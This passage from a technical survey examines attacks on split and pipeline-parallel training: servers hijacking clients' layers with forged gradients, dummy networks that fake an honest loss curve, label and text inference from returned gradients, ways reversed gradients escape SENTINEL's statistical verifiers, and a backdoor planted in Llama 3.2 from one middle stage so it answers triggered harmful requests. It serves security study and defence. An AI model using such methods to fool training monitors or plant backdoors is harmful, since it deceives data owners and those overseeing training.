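In an honest round, the client's loss affects f through the product g = r · ∂u/∂z. The client supplies r, but the server does the multiplication and sends the result. If the server sends something else, the labels have no influence on f. Erdoğan and colleagues pointed out in their SplitGuard paper that the loss that trains f under FSHA doesn't depend on the labels. A client could shuffle its labels at random and f would learn the same thing.

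By computing the loss, the client can therefore see how training seems to be going and may find a reason to stop, but it can't steer f. How much the client learns from the loss depends on how the server makes the forged inputs.

### Arbitrary forged inputs

Pasquini and colleagues first describe a server that sends arbitrary forged inputs and ignores the response. If the server sends fresh random numbers in every round, they contain no information about the client's examples, so f' can learn only how common each label is. With ten equally common classes, the loss settles near ln 10, or about 2.3, and accuracy stays around 10%.

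A client would probably notice this, though less easily if its classes are unbalanced. If 90% of the patients in a dataset are healthy, an f' that has learned only the class frequencies will classify everyone as healthy and be right 90% of the time. Its loss will settle at about 0.33, which the client might mistake for slow progress on a hard problem.

The server can do a little better with almost no effort by passing z through fixed, untrained layers. The forged inputs then differ between examples, and f' can learn something from the differences.

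### The dummy network

Later in their paper, when they discuss whether clients could detect the attack, Pasquini and colleagues propose a more careful version. The server trains a dummy network, s̃, that takes in the smashed data and produces the forged inputs, u = s̃(z). It updates the dummy network's weights, φ, using the response gradient:

φ ← φ − η · (∂u/∂φ)ᵀ r

This is the update an honest server would make to its own layers. An honest server would then multiply r by ∂u/∂z and send the result to the client. The hijacking server instead sends the gradient of its own objective, so the response gradient trains the dummy network but never reaches f.

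In this version, the server falsifies only g. The forged inputs are nearly genuine, because they come from a dummy network that is learning the agreed task. The client's loss falls because f' and the dummy network are both being trained to lower it.

The client's final layers, f', learn nothing useful from random forged inputs, but if the server uses a dummy network, they learn to classify the client's examples from that network's outputs. If the server has promised to hand over the middle layers after training, it can then hand over the dummy network, and the assembled model may work.

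The one-weight client shows how this can happen. As before, f(x) = wx, the private example is x = 2, and w starts at 1. The final layers now return their input unchanged, the label is 3, and the client's loss is ½(u − 3)². The dummy network multiplies z by a single weight, a, which starts at 1. The server steers z towards 4 with g = z − 4, and updates a with r · z. Both sides use a step size of 0.1. In the honest run, a stays at 1 and only w changes.

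| Round | z | a | Forged input u | Client's loss, hijacked | Client's loss, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.36 | 0.065 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 1.099 | 3.605 | 0.183 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 3.568 | 0.901 | 3.213 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 3.741 | 0.824 | 3.084 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 3.980 | 0.755 | 3.005 | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 |

The client's loss tends to zero in both runs. In the honest run w tends to 1.5, while in the hijacked run w tends to 2 and a to 0.75. The finished networks compute the same function, since 0.75 × 2x = 1.5x, so no test of the model's predictions could tell them apart. The only lasting difference is that the client's activation for this example is 4 instead of 3.

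The hijacked loss rises in round 3 because the dummy network is learning from activations that the server is changing at the same time. A real dummy network has the same problem until f settles, and under FSHA the target also changes while the pilot encoder trains.

### What the dummy network needs from the smashed data

The dummy network receives only z, so it can succeed only if z still contains information about the labels. Suppose the one-weight client has two examples, x = 2 with label 3 and x = −2 with label −3. Training with an honest server would give w = 1.5, which fits both. If a malicious server drives both activations to 0, w tends to 0 and the forged input tends to 0 for both examples, whatever a is. The loss on each example tends to 4.5. The dummy network also stops learning, because its gradient, r · z, tends to 0.

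FSHA should usually keep the information that the dummy network needs, because a classifier could in principle work from the reconstructed image. The exceptions are images that the attack reconstructs as the wrong kind of object, such as the bags that came out as shoes. The dummy network couldn't tell those bags from shoes either. An objective that keeps only one attribute of each image could destroy much more label information.

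Even if f's output contains the information needed for the task, that information may be hard to extract. In honest training, f learns features that help with the task, whereas under FSHA it learns something close to a re-encoding of the image. The dummy network and f' then have to learn the features that f would have learned. The server can compensate by making the dummy network larger than the layers it was supposed to run, because the client sees only the shape of the output.

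The closest measurement comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that the agreed task's loss fell more slowly under FSHA in label-sharing split learning. This suggests that hijacked features are harder to learn from, but the set-up may exaggerate the effect. The server held only five layers, so it could do little to compensate. The researchers also trained f with a step size of 0.00001 under FSHA, compared with an initial 0.001 in honest training.

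More encouraging evidence for the attacker comes from Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, who devised the SplitSpy attack. Their malicious server trains a legitimate classifier on the smashed data of a client that it is hijacking, and they report that this classifier keeps good accuracy. It differs from a dummy network in three ways:

- The server has the labels, so it can compute the loss itself.
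- It can update the classifier 20 times for each update of the client. A server that relies on response gradients gets only one per round, calculated for the u that it sent.
- SplitSpy sends the client the classifier's own gradients for some examples, which may help f keep label information.

A server that found its dummy network failing could use the last of these ideas and add a small amount of the honest gradient, r · ∂u/∂z, to the forged one. The response would then reach f, and the server would give up some control over f to get a better-looking loss.

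### Does the attack perform identically?

Pasquini and colleagues wrote that FSHA "performs identically" when the client keeps its labels, but they reported no experiment to support this. Their reconstruction results don't include a label-private run, and they did not test the dummy network. Their appendix specifies some final layers, but for a different attack, in which a client is malicious and the server is honest.

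Later papers don't seem to have filled the gap. Zhu and colleagues tested both arrangements but included FSHA only in the label-sharing experiments. Fu and colleagues argued that SplitSpy would also work against a client that keeps its labels, but they based this on combining their own label-sharing results with another team's results on inferring labels.

For the reconstructions, the claim hardly needs an experiment, because the forged gradient doesn't depend on the labels. If two runs start from the same weights and use the same batches and random numbers, f goes through exactly the same sequence of weights in both, whatever happens in f'.

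This holds only if the client's loss has no other route to f, and some ordinary training practices create one:

- **Shared weights.** Some language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score possible tokens at the output. If the client holds both ends and keeps them tied, the loss on forged inputs changes f as well as f'.
- **Joint gradient clipping.** Many training programs shrink the whole gradient when its overall size exceeds a limit. If the client does this for f and f' together, a large gradient in f' makes the step in f smaller.
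- **Schedules based on the loss.** A client may lower the step size or stop training when its validation loss levels off. With random forged inputs, this could happen before the attack has finished.

The first two would probably disturb the attack without defeating it. The third is a more serious problem for the server, which therefore has a practical reason to run a dummy network even if nobody is looking for an attack. The part of the claim that most needs testing is how well a dummy network can imitate an honest loss curve on real data.

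### What the response gradient reveals about the labels

The server can also use the response gradient to learn about the labels that the client is trying to protect, because the gradient depends on them. In the one-weight example, r = u − 3, where 3 is the label. The server chose u, so it can compute the label as u − r. After the first round, u = 2 and r = −1, which gives a label of 3.

The server can recover classification labels almost as easily if f' has no layers and the client only computes the loss. The client turns the scores u into probabilities p with the softmax function and uses the usual cross-entropy loss. For each example, the response gradient is p minus an array with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the second class is correct, the gradient is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and the server can read the label from the position of the only negative entry.

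If f' has layers, their weights scramble this pattern and the server has to infer the label. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) studied a client that keeps only the output layer. The server makes a copy of that layer with random initial weights, computes the gradient each possible label would produce, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one it received. The paper reported perfect accuracy, assuming the client trains on one example at a time.

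That method breaks down with more layers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *ExPLoit*, tried it on CIFAR-10 against a party with two final layers and got 10.99%, about the same as guessing. Their own attack also matches gradients, but it learns the unknown layers and the unknown labels together:

1. The attacker records the activation and the gradient for every example during one pass through the data.
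2. It creates a surrogate for the other party's layers and an adjustable surrogate label for each example.
3. It runs the recorded activations through the surrogate layers and computes the gradients that the surrogate labels would produce.
4. It adjusts both the layers and the labels until these gradients match the recorded ones. Extra loss terms push each label towards a single class that agrees with the surrogate's prediction, and keep the overall class proportions at values that the attacker knows in advance.

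After ten passes of training, the attack scored 99.96% on CIFAR-10 and 94.4% on CIFAR-100 at grouping examples with the same label. Its CIFAR-100 score was only 30.65% after the first pass, when the real layers were still changing quickly, and 65.74% after ten passes when the other party held more layers. The attacker still has to identify each group's label. A hijacking server could often do this by looking at the reconstructed images.

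Fu and colleagues rely on such an attack, apparently from an earlier version of the same work. They cite 97.5% accuracy for it after one pass, when the split model was only about 40% accurate. They conclude that a server could infer the missing labels and use them to run SplitSpy.

But the gradient travels between different parties in the two settings. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiments, one party owns the inputs and another owns the labels. The label owner sends the gradient to the input owner, who is the attacker. In label-private split learning, one client owns both the inputs and the labels, and the server is the attacker.

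This difference probably doesn't matter much. The attack uses only the activations and their gradients, and the server has both u and r. Clients also tend to keep only a few final layers, which makes the attack easier. But Kariyappa and Qureshi's attacker follows the protocol, and nobody seems to have measured the attack's accuracy while the server is also hijacking f.

*Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) presents a simpler approach and covers cases where either a client or a server is the party without labels. Examples with the same label tend to produce similar gradients, so the attacker can group the examples without modelling the other party's layers.

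All of these attackers are passive. A malicious server could make the grouping much easier by sending the same forged input for every example in a batch. Only the label would then differ between examples, so the client would return identical response gradients for examples with the same label, unless f' includes something random such as dropout. The client's loss would be poor in that round, so the server might do this only occasionally.

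Labels can also leak without any gradient matching. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments where the client kept its labels, a passive server trained its middle layers honestly, used labelled public data to train imitations of both f and f', and inferred about 98% of the client's CIFAR-10 labels. The researchers attribute the leak to what the middle layers had learned about the private data.

A hijacking server that has inferred the labels can use objectives that treat each class differently. It can also train its dummy network further between rounds, using the inferred labels and a surrogate for f'.

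A client can protect its labels by adding noise to the response gradient, but this can make the model much less accurate. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that on MNIST, enough noise to cut the attack's accuracy by 77% lowered the model's test accuracy by only 4%. On CIFAR-10, noise that cut the attack's accuracy by 79% lowered test accuracy by 38%.

### Language models

With a language model, a server that infers the labels recovers the client's text. Miao and colleagues study this in *Gradient Mirage*. Their client sends the gradient from its final layers to the server, as in the hijacking attack, but their server follows the protocol.

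The server runs its own output u through the public pre-trained version of the client's final layers and searches for the sequence of tokens whose gradient best matches r. Split learning makes this search easier because the server already has u and needs to find only the labels. The response gradient also has a separate row for each position in each example, whereas the weight gradients that clients share in federated learning mix all the examples in a batch.

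Gradient Mirage defends against this by making the response gradient inconsistent with the loss the attacker assumes. The client trains its final layers on all the tokens but computes the response gradient from a loss that leaves some of them out. It then randomly changes the gradient's size and direction before sending it. Miao and colleagues report that this protects much better than earlier defences at a similar quality of fine-tuning.

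This defence protects the labels but would do little to stop hijacking. The server's forged gradient doesn't depend on r, so disguising r doesn't affect it. The disguised response must still be good enough to train an honest server's layers, so it should also be good enough to train a dummy network. Any defence that keeps the response useful for the agreed task is likely to have this limitation.

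A second 2026 study, Politis and Pappas's *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, shows that the response gradient can leak information even when the client has disguised everything else. The study examined a system that splits the language model Qwen3-0.6B between a trusted machine and an untrusted cloud server. The trusted machine computes the loss and sends the response gradient to the cloud, so the gradient again travels in the same direction as in the hijacking attack.

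To hide the real data, the trusted machine mixes 32 real rows of activations with 48 decoys in each message. The loss ignores the decoys, so their gradients are exactly zero, and the cloud can identify the real rows by their nonzero gradients. This worked on all 4,096 messages in each of nine runs. The system had passed its original privacy test because that test covered only the activations sent to the cloud.

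Knowing which rows were real revealed little text. An attack on the rows' contents beat a baseline that always guesses the most common token by only 0.65 to 1.5 percentage points, probably because the system also compressed, rotated and added noise to the activations. Limiting the size of each row's gradient and adding noise stopped the leak and raised the cross-entropy loss by about 0.01 nats. Politis and Pappas did not test a server that tampers with its messages, so the result doesn't show how much more a server could learn by choosing the activations that the trusted machine responds to.

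## A malicious party at different positions in a stack of splits

In the attacks described so far, one server holds everything the client doesn't. Multi-hop split learning puts several parties in a row, each with one stage of the network, and any of them could be the attacker. How much the attacker can do depends on which stages lie below it, towards the data, and which lie above it, towards the loss.

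In Vepakomma and colleagues' version, all but the last party are clients, so the malicious party could be another hospital. Shabbir and colleagues describe a looser version in which clients and servers come in almost any order, as long as the data owner holds the first stage and the holder of the last stage computes the loss. For example, a hospital could hold the first and last stages while cloud companies run the ones between. The survey *Split and Aggregation Learning for Foundation Models Over Mobile Embodied AI Network* (2026) lists multi-hop among the current configurations for large models.

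One practical reason to add stages is to reduce the memory each machine needs. *MP-SL* (Tirana, Lalis and Chatzopoulos, 2024) gives the example of training the image network VGG-19 with 100 data owners, which takes 80 GB on the machine that runs the middle layers. The system splits those layers into smaller stages and runs each on a cheaper machine, while every data owner keeps its own first and last layers.

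### The stages below the attacker

Number the stages from 1, which takes in the private data, to p, which computes the loss. Stage i turns the activations hᵢ₋₁ into hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁), where h₀ is the private data x. In an honest round, stage i receives the gradient gᵢ = ∂L/∂hᵢ from the stage above, updates its weights, and passes down

gᵢ₋₁ = (∂hᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁)ᵀ gᵢ

An attacker at stage k receives hₖ₋₁ from stage k−1, chooses an objective M(hₖ₋₁), and sends back the forged gradient ∂M/∂hₖ₋₁. When stage k−1 applies this gradient, it takes a gradient descent step on M, as the client did in the two-party case. It also multiplies the gradient by its own derivatives, which gives ∂M/∂hₖ₋₂ by the chain rule, and sends the result to stage k−2. Stage k−2 and every stage before it therefore also take a gradient descent step on M.

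Together, stages 1 to k−1 behave like one deep client whose layers are on different machines. The attacker doesn't need to know how many machines there are, because it computes the forged gradient from hₖ₋₁ alone.

Suppose stages 1 and 2 each multiply their input by a single weight, both weights start at 1, and the private example is x = 2. The attacker at stage 3 sees h₂ = 2 and wants it to be 4, so it sends down the gradient 2 − 4 = −2. All parties use a step size of 0.1.

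- **Stage 2** multiplies −2 by its input, 2, and moves its weight from 1 to 1.4. It also multiplies −2 by its old weight, 1, and passes −2 down.
- **Stage 1** multiplies −2 by its input, 2, and moves its weight from 1 to 1.4.

In the next round h₂ is 2 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 3.92. Over many rounds both weights approach about 1.41 and h₂ approaches 4. A single client holding both weights would have made the same updates.

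The match is exact only if all the stages use the same settings and compute the gradient they pass down before changing their weights. Real parties may choose different step sizes or optimisers, which changes how fast each stage's weights change, but the objective is still M. If a party froze its weights, its stage would learn nothing but would still pass the forged gradient on.

### The stages above the attacker

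Stages k+1 to p receive a forged input, h̃ₖ, in place of the attacker's honest output. They compute the loss from it and train to reduce

L(fₚ(…fₖ₊₁(h̃ₖ)), y)

The attacker controls the input to this loss, but whoever holds the top stage controls the labels and the formula. The attacker can therefore influence the stages above it much as someone tampering with training data could, while for the stages below it, it chooses the training objective.

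In the example, let stage 4 multiply its input by a weight that starts at 1, with a loss of ½(h₄ − 3)². Suppose the attacker always sends it the forged input 1. Stage 4's weight then tends to 3 and its loss to zero, so the top of the stack appears to have trained well. But the stages on either side of the attacker no longer work together. If an honest party took over stage 3 with a weight of 1, the network would output 1.41 × 1.41 × 2 × 3, or about 12, instead of the target of 3.

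A constant input works here only because there is one example. With more data, the attacker would need to train a dummy network on the response gradient gₖ to keep the upper stages' loss falling.

Sending forged inputs to the stages above doesn't interfere with hijacking the stages below, because the forged gradient doesn't depend on the gradient returned from above. An attacker that forged activations and then honestly back-propagated the returned gradient would affect every stage in the stack, but with much less control over the result.

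### Bottom, middle, top and two attackers

| Attacker's position | Stages whose objective it sets | Stages that train on its forged inputs | What comes back from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (stage 1) | None | 2 to p | A response gradient |
| Middle (stage k) | 1 to k−1 | k+1 to p | A response gradient |
| Top (stage p) | 1 to p−1 | None | Nothing |
| Two attackers, at stages j and k, with j below k | j sets it for 1 to j−1; k sets it for j+1 to k−1 | Those from j+1 to k−1 train on j's; those from k+1 to p train on k's | Each receives a response gradient, unless k is the top stage |

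A malicious party at the bottom of the stack has nobody below it to hijack, and it has no reason to reconstruct the private data entering the stack because it already holds that data. It can still spoil the training of everyone above it.

The top of the stack is the easiest place to hijack from. An attacker there has no response gradient to discard, and no party above it expects sensible activations. It also computes the loss itself, so it can report any value. A server in label-sharing split learning holds this position. An attacker in the middle can do the same to the stages below it, but it also has to keep the stages above it from failing visibly.

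When two attackers pursue different aims, the lower one determines the data owner's training objective. The upper attacker's forged gradient trains the honest stages between the two, then reaches stage j, where the lower attacker replaces it. In general, an honest stage gets its objective from the nearest attacker above it and its inputs from the nearest attacker below it. If there is no attacker above, the stage gets the true loss, and if there is none below, it gets the true data.

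Two cooperating attackers can also copy an honest stage between them. The lower one sends it inputs of their choice, the upper one records the outputs, and with enough input-output pairs they can train a copy. A server in two-party split learning can't do this to the client's first layers.

Vepakomma and colleagues also described branching arrangements, in which several clients' activations are joined and sent to another client or to several servers. An attacker above such a join can steer all the branches below it, because the forged gradient divides into one part for each client.

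If several servers train different tasks on the same activations, the clients' layers learn from the sum of the servers' gradients. A single malicious server adds its objective to the honest servers' objectives rather than replacing them. It could still outweigh them by sending much larger gradients. Adam would not prevent this, because it rescales the sum without changing each server's share of it.

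### Does position matter for feature-space hijacking?

Pasquini and colleagues wrote that with several splits, a malicious party can always carry out FSHA "despite its position in the stack". The derivation above supports this claim for an attacker in the middle or at the top. The claim fails for an attacker at the bottom, and a second attacker lower down can block the attack.

Position also affects how well an attacker can reconstruct the private data. The activations that reach stage k can't contain more information about that data than those at any boundary closer to the data owner. If one boundary is narrow, as in *LightSplit*, every attacker above it has to work from the activations that pass through it. An attacker directly above the data owner might see thousands of numbers per image.

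Pasquini and colleagues did not test the claim with more than two parties. Their depth experiment supports it indirectly, because honest stages below an attacker act like a deeper client, and extra depth only slowed FSHA. This suggests that a few ordinary stages would not stop the attack. But one client held all the layers and trained them with one set of settings, and the experiment provides little evidence about dozens of layers or a narrow boundary.

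No direct test seems to exist. Shabbir and colleagues, who reviewed attacks and defences published from 2021 to 2025, found that multi-hop split learning had received "minimal attention". None of the attacks in their summary targets it. Other security work on multi-party training has addressed different problems:

- **Eavesdroppers.** In *Optimizing Model Splitting and Device Task Assignment* (2025), some devices train the network while others transmit deceptive signals, so that outsiders cannot intercept the exchange. The scheme does not address a malicious device inside the chain.
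- **Correct training.** *Split-n-Chain* (2025) offers privacy guarantees for a network divided among data owners, intermediate nodes and a final node. Its experiments, with two and three intermediate nodes, compare the training loss with that of a single machine. They do not include an attack on a neighbouring stage.
- **Servers side by side.** *Make Split, not Hijack* (2024) considers FSHA with two servers, but each holds a scrambled share of the same activations. Neither server is above the other, so the study doesn't test position.

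### Do more stages make hijacking harder?

Tirana and colleagues argue that splitting a model into more stages protects it, because each machine holds fewer layers and has less information about the whole. They cite PCAT, an attack in which a server uses its trained layers to build an imitation of the client's first layers. PCAT is weaker when the server holds fewer layers.

This argument doesn't apply to hijacking. An attacker using FSHA doesn't need the honest layers it was supposed to run, so a machine assigned one layer has as much control over the stages below it as a machine assigned twenty.

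Extra stages may even increase the risk. Every machine in the middle of the stack is above the data owner's first layers, so any of them could hijack those layers. If each machine independently has a 5% chance of being malicious, the risk of hijacking is 5% with one machine and 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, with four, the largest number in Tirana and colleagues' memory measurements.

However, a stack with more stages may also include parties who can check each other's work. Most research on how well this works is on the training of large language models.

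### Disrupting a language model from the middle

Pipeline-parallel training usually splits a model because it is too large for one machine, not to hide data. Some projects want to recruit machines from volunteers or paid strangers across the internet, so a stranger's machine could hold a middle stage.

Lu, Yuan and colleagues tested two simple attacks in this setting in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. The researchers assumed the first and last stages were safe and had an attacker take over a random stage between them in a chosen fraction of training rounds. The forward attack reversed the sign of every activation that stage passed up. The backward attack replaced the gradient it passed down with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

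The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 30 is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among 30 tokens. When the attacker interfered in 70% of the rounds, the damage was usually severe. Either attack raised the perplexity of the language model OPT-350M, fine-tuned on web pages, from 41 to about 3,580. The smallest effect came from the forward attack on the same model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which raised perplexity from 30 to 52.

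The results at 30% are hard to interpret. In seven of twelve combinations of model, dataset and attack, the attacked model ended with a lower perplexity than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the clean models had overfitted because the experiments didn't use dropout, a common safeguard that randomly switches off activations during training. The baseline was therefore poor, and the 30% figures can't show how much occasional interference harms a well-trained model.

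An honest neighbour can't easily detect either attack, because it has no second copy of the message to compare with the one it received. Lu and colleagues give the example of an array of zeros, which the next stage could not recognise as forged.

Their defence gives each stage a copy of the layers below it. Stage i runs stage i−1's layers on the input that stage i−1 reports having used, and compares the result with the activations it received. Stage i also receives stage i−2's output directly, over a separate connection, so the attacker can't pass the check by inventing an input to match its false output. Similar checks apply to the gradients as they pass down the stack. When a check fails in the forward pass, a trusted central server routes the data around the two suspect stages.

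With a forward attack in half of the rounds, this defense kept GPT2-1.5B's perplexity on the web pages at 37. Without the defense, perplexity was 2,435 under attack and 53 with no attack. The defended model probably did better than the unattacked one because skipping stages also reduced overfitting.

The downward check should also catch hijacking. The stage below stage k could use its own copy of stage k to compute the product of gₖ and stage k's derivatives, and a forged gradient would not match that product. This check would usually be impractical for a split learning client, because the client would have to store and run the layers it handed to the server for lack of computing power.

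### SENTINEL's moving averages

According to *SENTINEL*, a paper from the company Pluralis Research, duplicating every stage's work halves the speed of training. The paper instead uses statistical checks, run by trusted machines called verifiers that sit between stages. Several workers hold identical copies of each stage and process different batches, so a verifier can compare their messages.

The check on activations works as follows, and gradients get the same treatment.

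1. **Averaging.** The verifier keeps a moving average m of the workers' activations. At each step it sets m ← 0.9m + 0.1h̄, where h̄ is the current average across the workers on that stage. For gradients, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.
2. **Measuring.** It measures how far each worker's message is from the previous moving average. It uses four measures, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries whose sign differs.
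3. **Flagging.** It flags a message whose distance from the average is unusual compared with recent honest distances. The limit starts at 1.5 times the spread of the middle half of those distances on either side of their median, and adjusts to keep false alarms rare.
4. **Banning.** A worker with an extreme deviation is banned at once. Others are banned after five smaller violations, and a worker can clear a violation by behaving normally for 100 steps.

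A corrupted activation can make honest later stages look suspicious too, so when a verifier flags a worker, it notifies the later verifiers not to flag their own workers for that batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the stored average gradient in place of the affected gradients, and training continues.

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages with eight workers each. A quarter of each stage's workers were malicious, and only a quarter of those attacked at the same time. The table shows the validation loss after 5,000 steps.

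| What the malicious workers sent | Loss without checks | Loss with *SENTINEL* |
|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations with reversed signs | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Random gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients of zero | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with reversed signs | 3.89 | 3.89 |

A model that gave equal probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's standard vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. A small number of malicious workers sending zeros had therefore made the model's predictions useless.

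The developers give two reasons why forged activations are often more destructive than forged gradients. Activations are normally orders of magnitude larger than gradients, which leaves room for bigger changes. Forged activations also affect the forward pass of every later stage and, through the loss, the gradients of all stages, whereas a forged gradient affects only the stages below it. This applies to attackers that pass the resulting gradients down, as these did, but a hijacker would replace those gradients.

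### Why reversed gradients escaped

*SENTINEL* caught none of the workers that reversed the signs of their gradients. Honest gradients point in different directions for different batches, so their moving average is probably close to zero. A gradient and its exact opposite would then be about equally far from that average.

The attack did little harm, largely because of the training set-up. Only about one worker in 16 was attacking at any moment, and the honest workers on each stage outweighed the attacker when they combined their weight updates. Two-party split learning has only one server, so if it reversed every gradient, the client's first layers would be updated to increase the agreed loss in every round.

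This gap matters for hijacking because a hijacker can also send gradients of ordinary size that point the wrong way. The verifiers might still catch these, since they caught every worker that sent gradients from 100 steps earlier, even though one would expect those to look ordinary too.

Of the attacks tested, the closest to steering was one designed with the check in mind. The malicious workers kept their own moving averages and sent messages that drifted from those averages towards a fixed target. Without checks, this raised the loss to about 7.78, whether the workers forged activations or gradients. *SENTINEL* caught all the malicious workers. But a fixed target for the messages does not give the lower stages another task to learn, and the researchers measured only the damage to the agreed task.

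The theoretical guarantee also concerns convergence on the agreed loss. *SENTINEL* proves that, under certain conditions, undetected workers can move the end point of training only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. The proof doesn't limit what an attacker could learn about the private data, and *SENTINEL* leaves privacy attacks and backdoors outside its scope.

### What the check has to assume

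*SENTINEL* depends on several kinds of trust:

- **Honest ends.** The first and last stages are honest, since they handle the users' data and compute the loss.
- **An honest majority at each stage.** Fewer than half of the workers on any stage are malicious.
- **Trusted verifiers.** All messages pass through machines that the project's organiser controls.
- **An honest start.** Only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers learn what normal messages look like.

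The honest majority has to hold at every stage, and a majority across the whole project isn't enough. The developers calculated how many malicious workers a project can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. With p stages, d workers on each, and an acceptable failure probability of ε, the number is at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages with 16 workers each, and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 19 malicious workers out of 256. For the 128-worker arrangement in the main experiments, the result is negative. The formula is too conservative to guarantee an honest majority with so few workers per stage, so a negative result doesn't mean an honest majority was unlikely. The experiments avoided the problem by fixing the number of malicious workers on each stage.

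Label-private split learning satisfies the first assumption, because the client holds both ends, but it usually fails the second. If a malicious company runs a middle stage alone, the whole stage is malicious, and the moving average is computed only from the attacker's messages. There may also be no honest period at the start, since a server can begin hijacking in the first round.

The attacks in both studies were meant to ruin a model. Unlike FSHA, reversed activations, zeros and random numbers do not give the lower stages a consistent new objective. The experiments show that one party in the middle can do great damage to a stack, but not that it can train its neighbours for its own task.

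### A backdoor planted from one middle stage

A malicious party at a middle stage can also give the whole model a chosen behaviour without hijacking anyone. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

One experiment divided the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 into four equal stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage, so it could not see the model's input or output text or directly change the other stages' weights. It altered the weights of its own stage so that the finished model would answer harmful requests if they contained a trigger.

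A separate safety model judged the answers. With the trigger present, the share of safe answers fell from 80% in the normally trained model to 6% in the attacked one. The backdoor barely affected the validation loss on the finance data, so the model's owner would have seen little sign of it there. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

The attacker needed a copy of the original model and had to know which layers it would hold. Both conditions are plausible when strangers fine-tune a public model together, but less so when a client keeps its architecture secret. The evidence is also limited to one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one position in the stack.

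In training hijacking, the attacker uses forged gradients to change other parties' weights, and its own layers matter little. In Ersoy and colleagues' attack, the attacker changes its own weights, and the other stages pass the effects through to the output. This attack therefore works only while the altered stage remains in the model, whereas a client's hijacked first layers keep their changed weights even if the client later switches to another server.

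The difference also affects which defences might help. Checking that a gradient is the correct product of the response and the stage's current derivatives would not expose the backdoor, because a stage with altered weights can still compute its messages correctly. Lu and colleagues' duplicate layers might expose it if the neighbour updates its copy independently, because the two sets of weights would then diverge, and so would their outputs.

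## Other tasks the server can impose: attribute inference and backdoors

The server can use a hijacked client for more than reconstructing images. In FSHA, the forged gradient pulls the client's activations towards the pilot encoder's, and the decoder affects the client only by shaping what the pilot encoder learns. If the server trains the pilot encoder for another task, it can impose that task on the client with the same discriminator and the same kind of forged gradient.

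### Inferring one attribute of each person

Pasquini and colleagues replaced the decoder with a classifier, C, that predicts one attribute of the person in a picture, such as gender. For this the server needs public images x_pub together with the attribute of each one, a_pub. It trains the pilot encoder P and the classifier to minimise

L = H(C(P(x_pub)), a_pub)

where H is the cross-entropy loss. The pilot encoder can now discard everything in the image that doesn't help to predict the attribute. The rest of the attack is unchanged, except that the server computes C(f(x)) to read the attribute of each private image from the smashed data.

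The classifier is a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it is above a threshold. It can only separate classes with a flat boundary, so the pilot encoder has to put men's activations on one side and women's on the other. Once the discriminator has drawn the client's activations into the same space, the boundary should separate men from women there too.

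Training the client directly on the classifier's loss would be simpler, but it would require the attribute of every private image, which the server is trying to infer.

Pasquini and colleagues tested how well the attack infers gender, using different combinations of CelebA and UTKFace as the private and public data. Accuracy passed 90% for every combination, in fewer rounds than full reconstruction took. One likely reason is that inferring gender only requires an activation to fall on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes, whereas reconstruction requires thousands of numbers to be roughly right.

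They also tried to recognise individuals in the AT&T dataset, which has ten photographs of each of 40 people. A classifier with 40 outputs reached perfect accuracy within a few rounds, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But the server needed labelled photographs of the same 40 people to train the classifier, so it could not identify anyone else.

### Labels, balance and the passive alternative

Unlike reconstruction, attribute inference needs labelled public data, and how easily the server can get the labels depends on the attribute. Anyone can label faces by apparent gender, but to infer a diagnosis the server would need medical records that already contain it. Pasquini and colleagues call the need for labels the only limitation, and point out that the same method can also infer categories, numerical quantities and several attributes at once.

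Distribution matching also limits accuracy when the attribute's frequency differs between the public and private images. Suppose half of the public images show women, but only 20% of the private ones do. If the client's activations matched the pilot encoder's distribution perfectly, the classifier would label half of the private images as women, and at least 30% of its answers would be wrong. An imperfect match would cause fewer of these errors. CelebA and UTKFace both have fairly even numbers of men and women, so the gender tests don't show how serious the problem is.

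A server can also infer attributes without hijacking, by training a classifier on smashed data from its own imitation of the client. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (2023) treats such inference as possible for parties that follow the protocol, and hijacking as a way to improve it. Hijacking should help most when the agreed task would lead f to discard the attribute. The gender tests did not include a passive attacker, so it is unclear how much of the 90% came from the forged gradients.

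Pasquini and colleagues call their attack property inference. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) reserves that term for inferring facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of women in it, and argues that this usually poses little privacy risk. By that definition, the attack that infers gender is attribute inference, because it reveals something about each person.

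Text could also reveal attributes, such as its author's identity, political leaning and mood, which Liu and colleagues mention. However, they do not mark any attribute inference attack, or FSHA, as tested on language models.

### Why a backdoor has to preserve the agreed task

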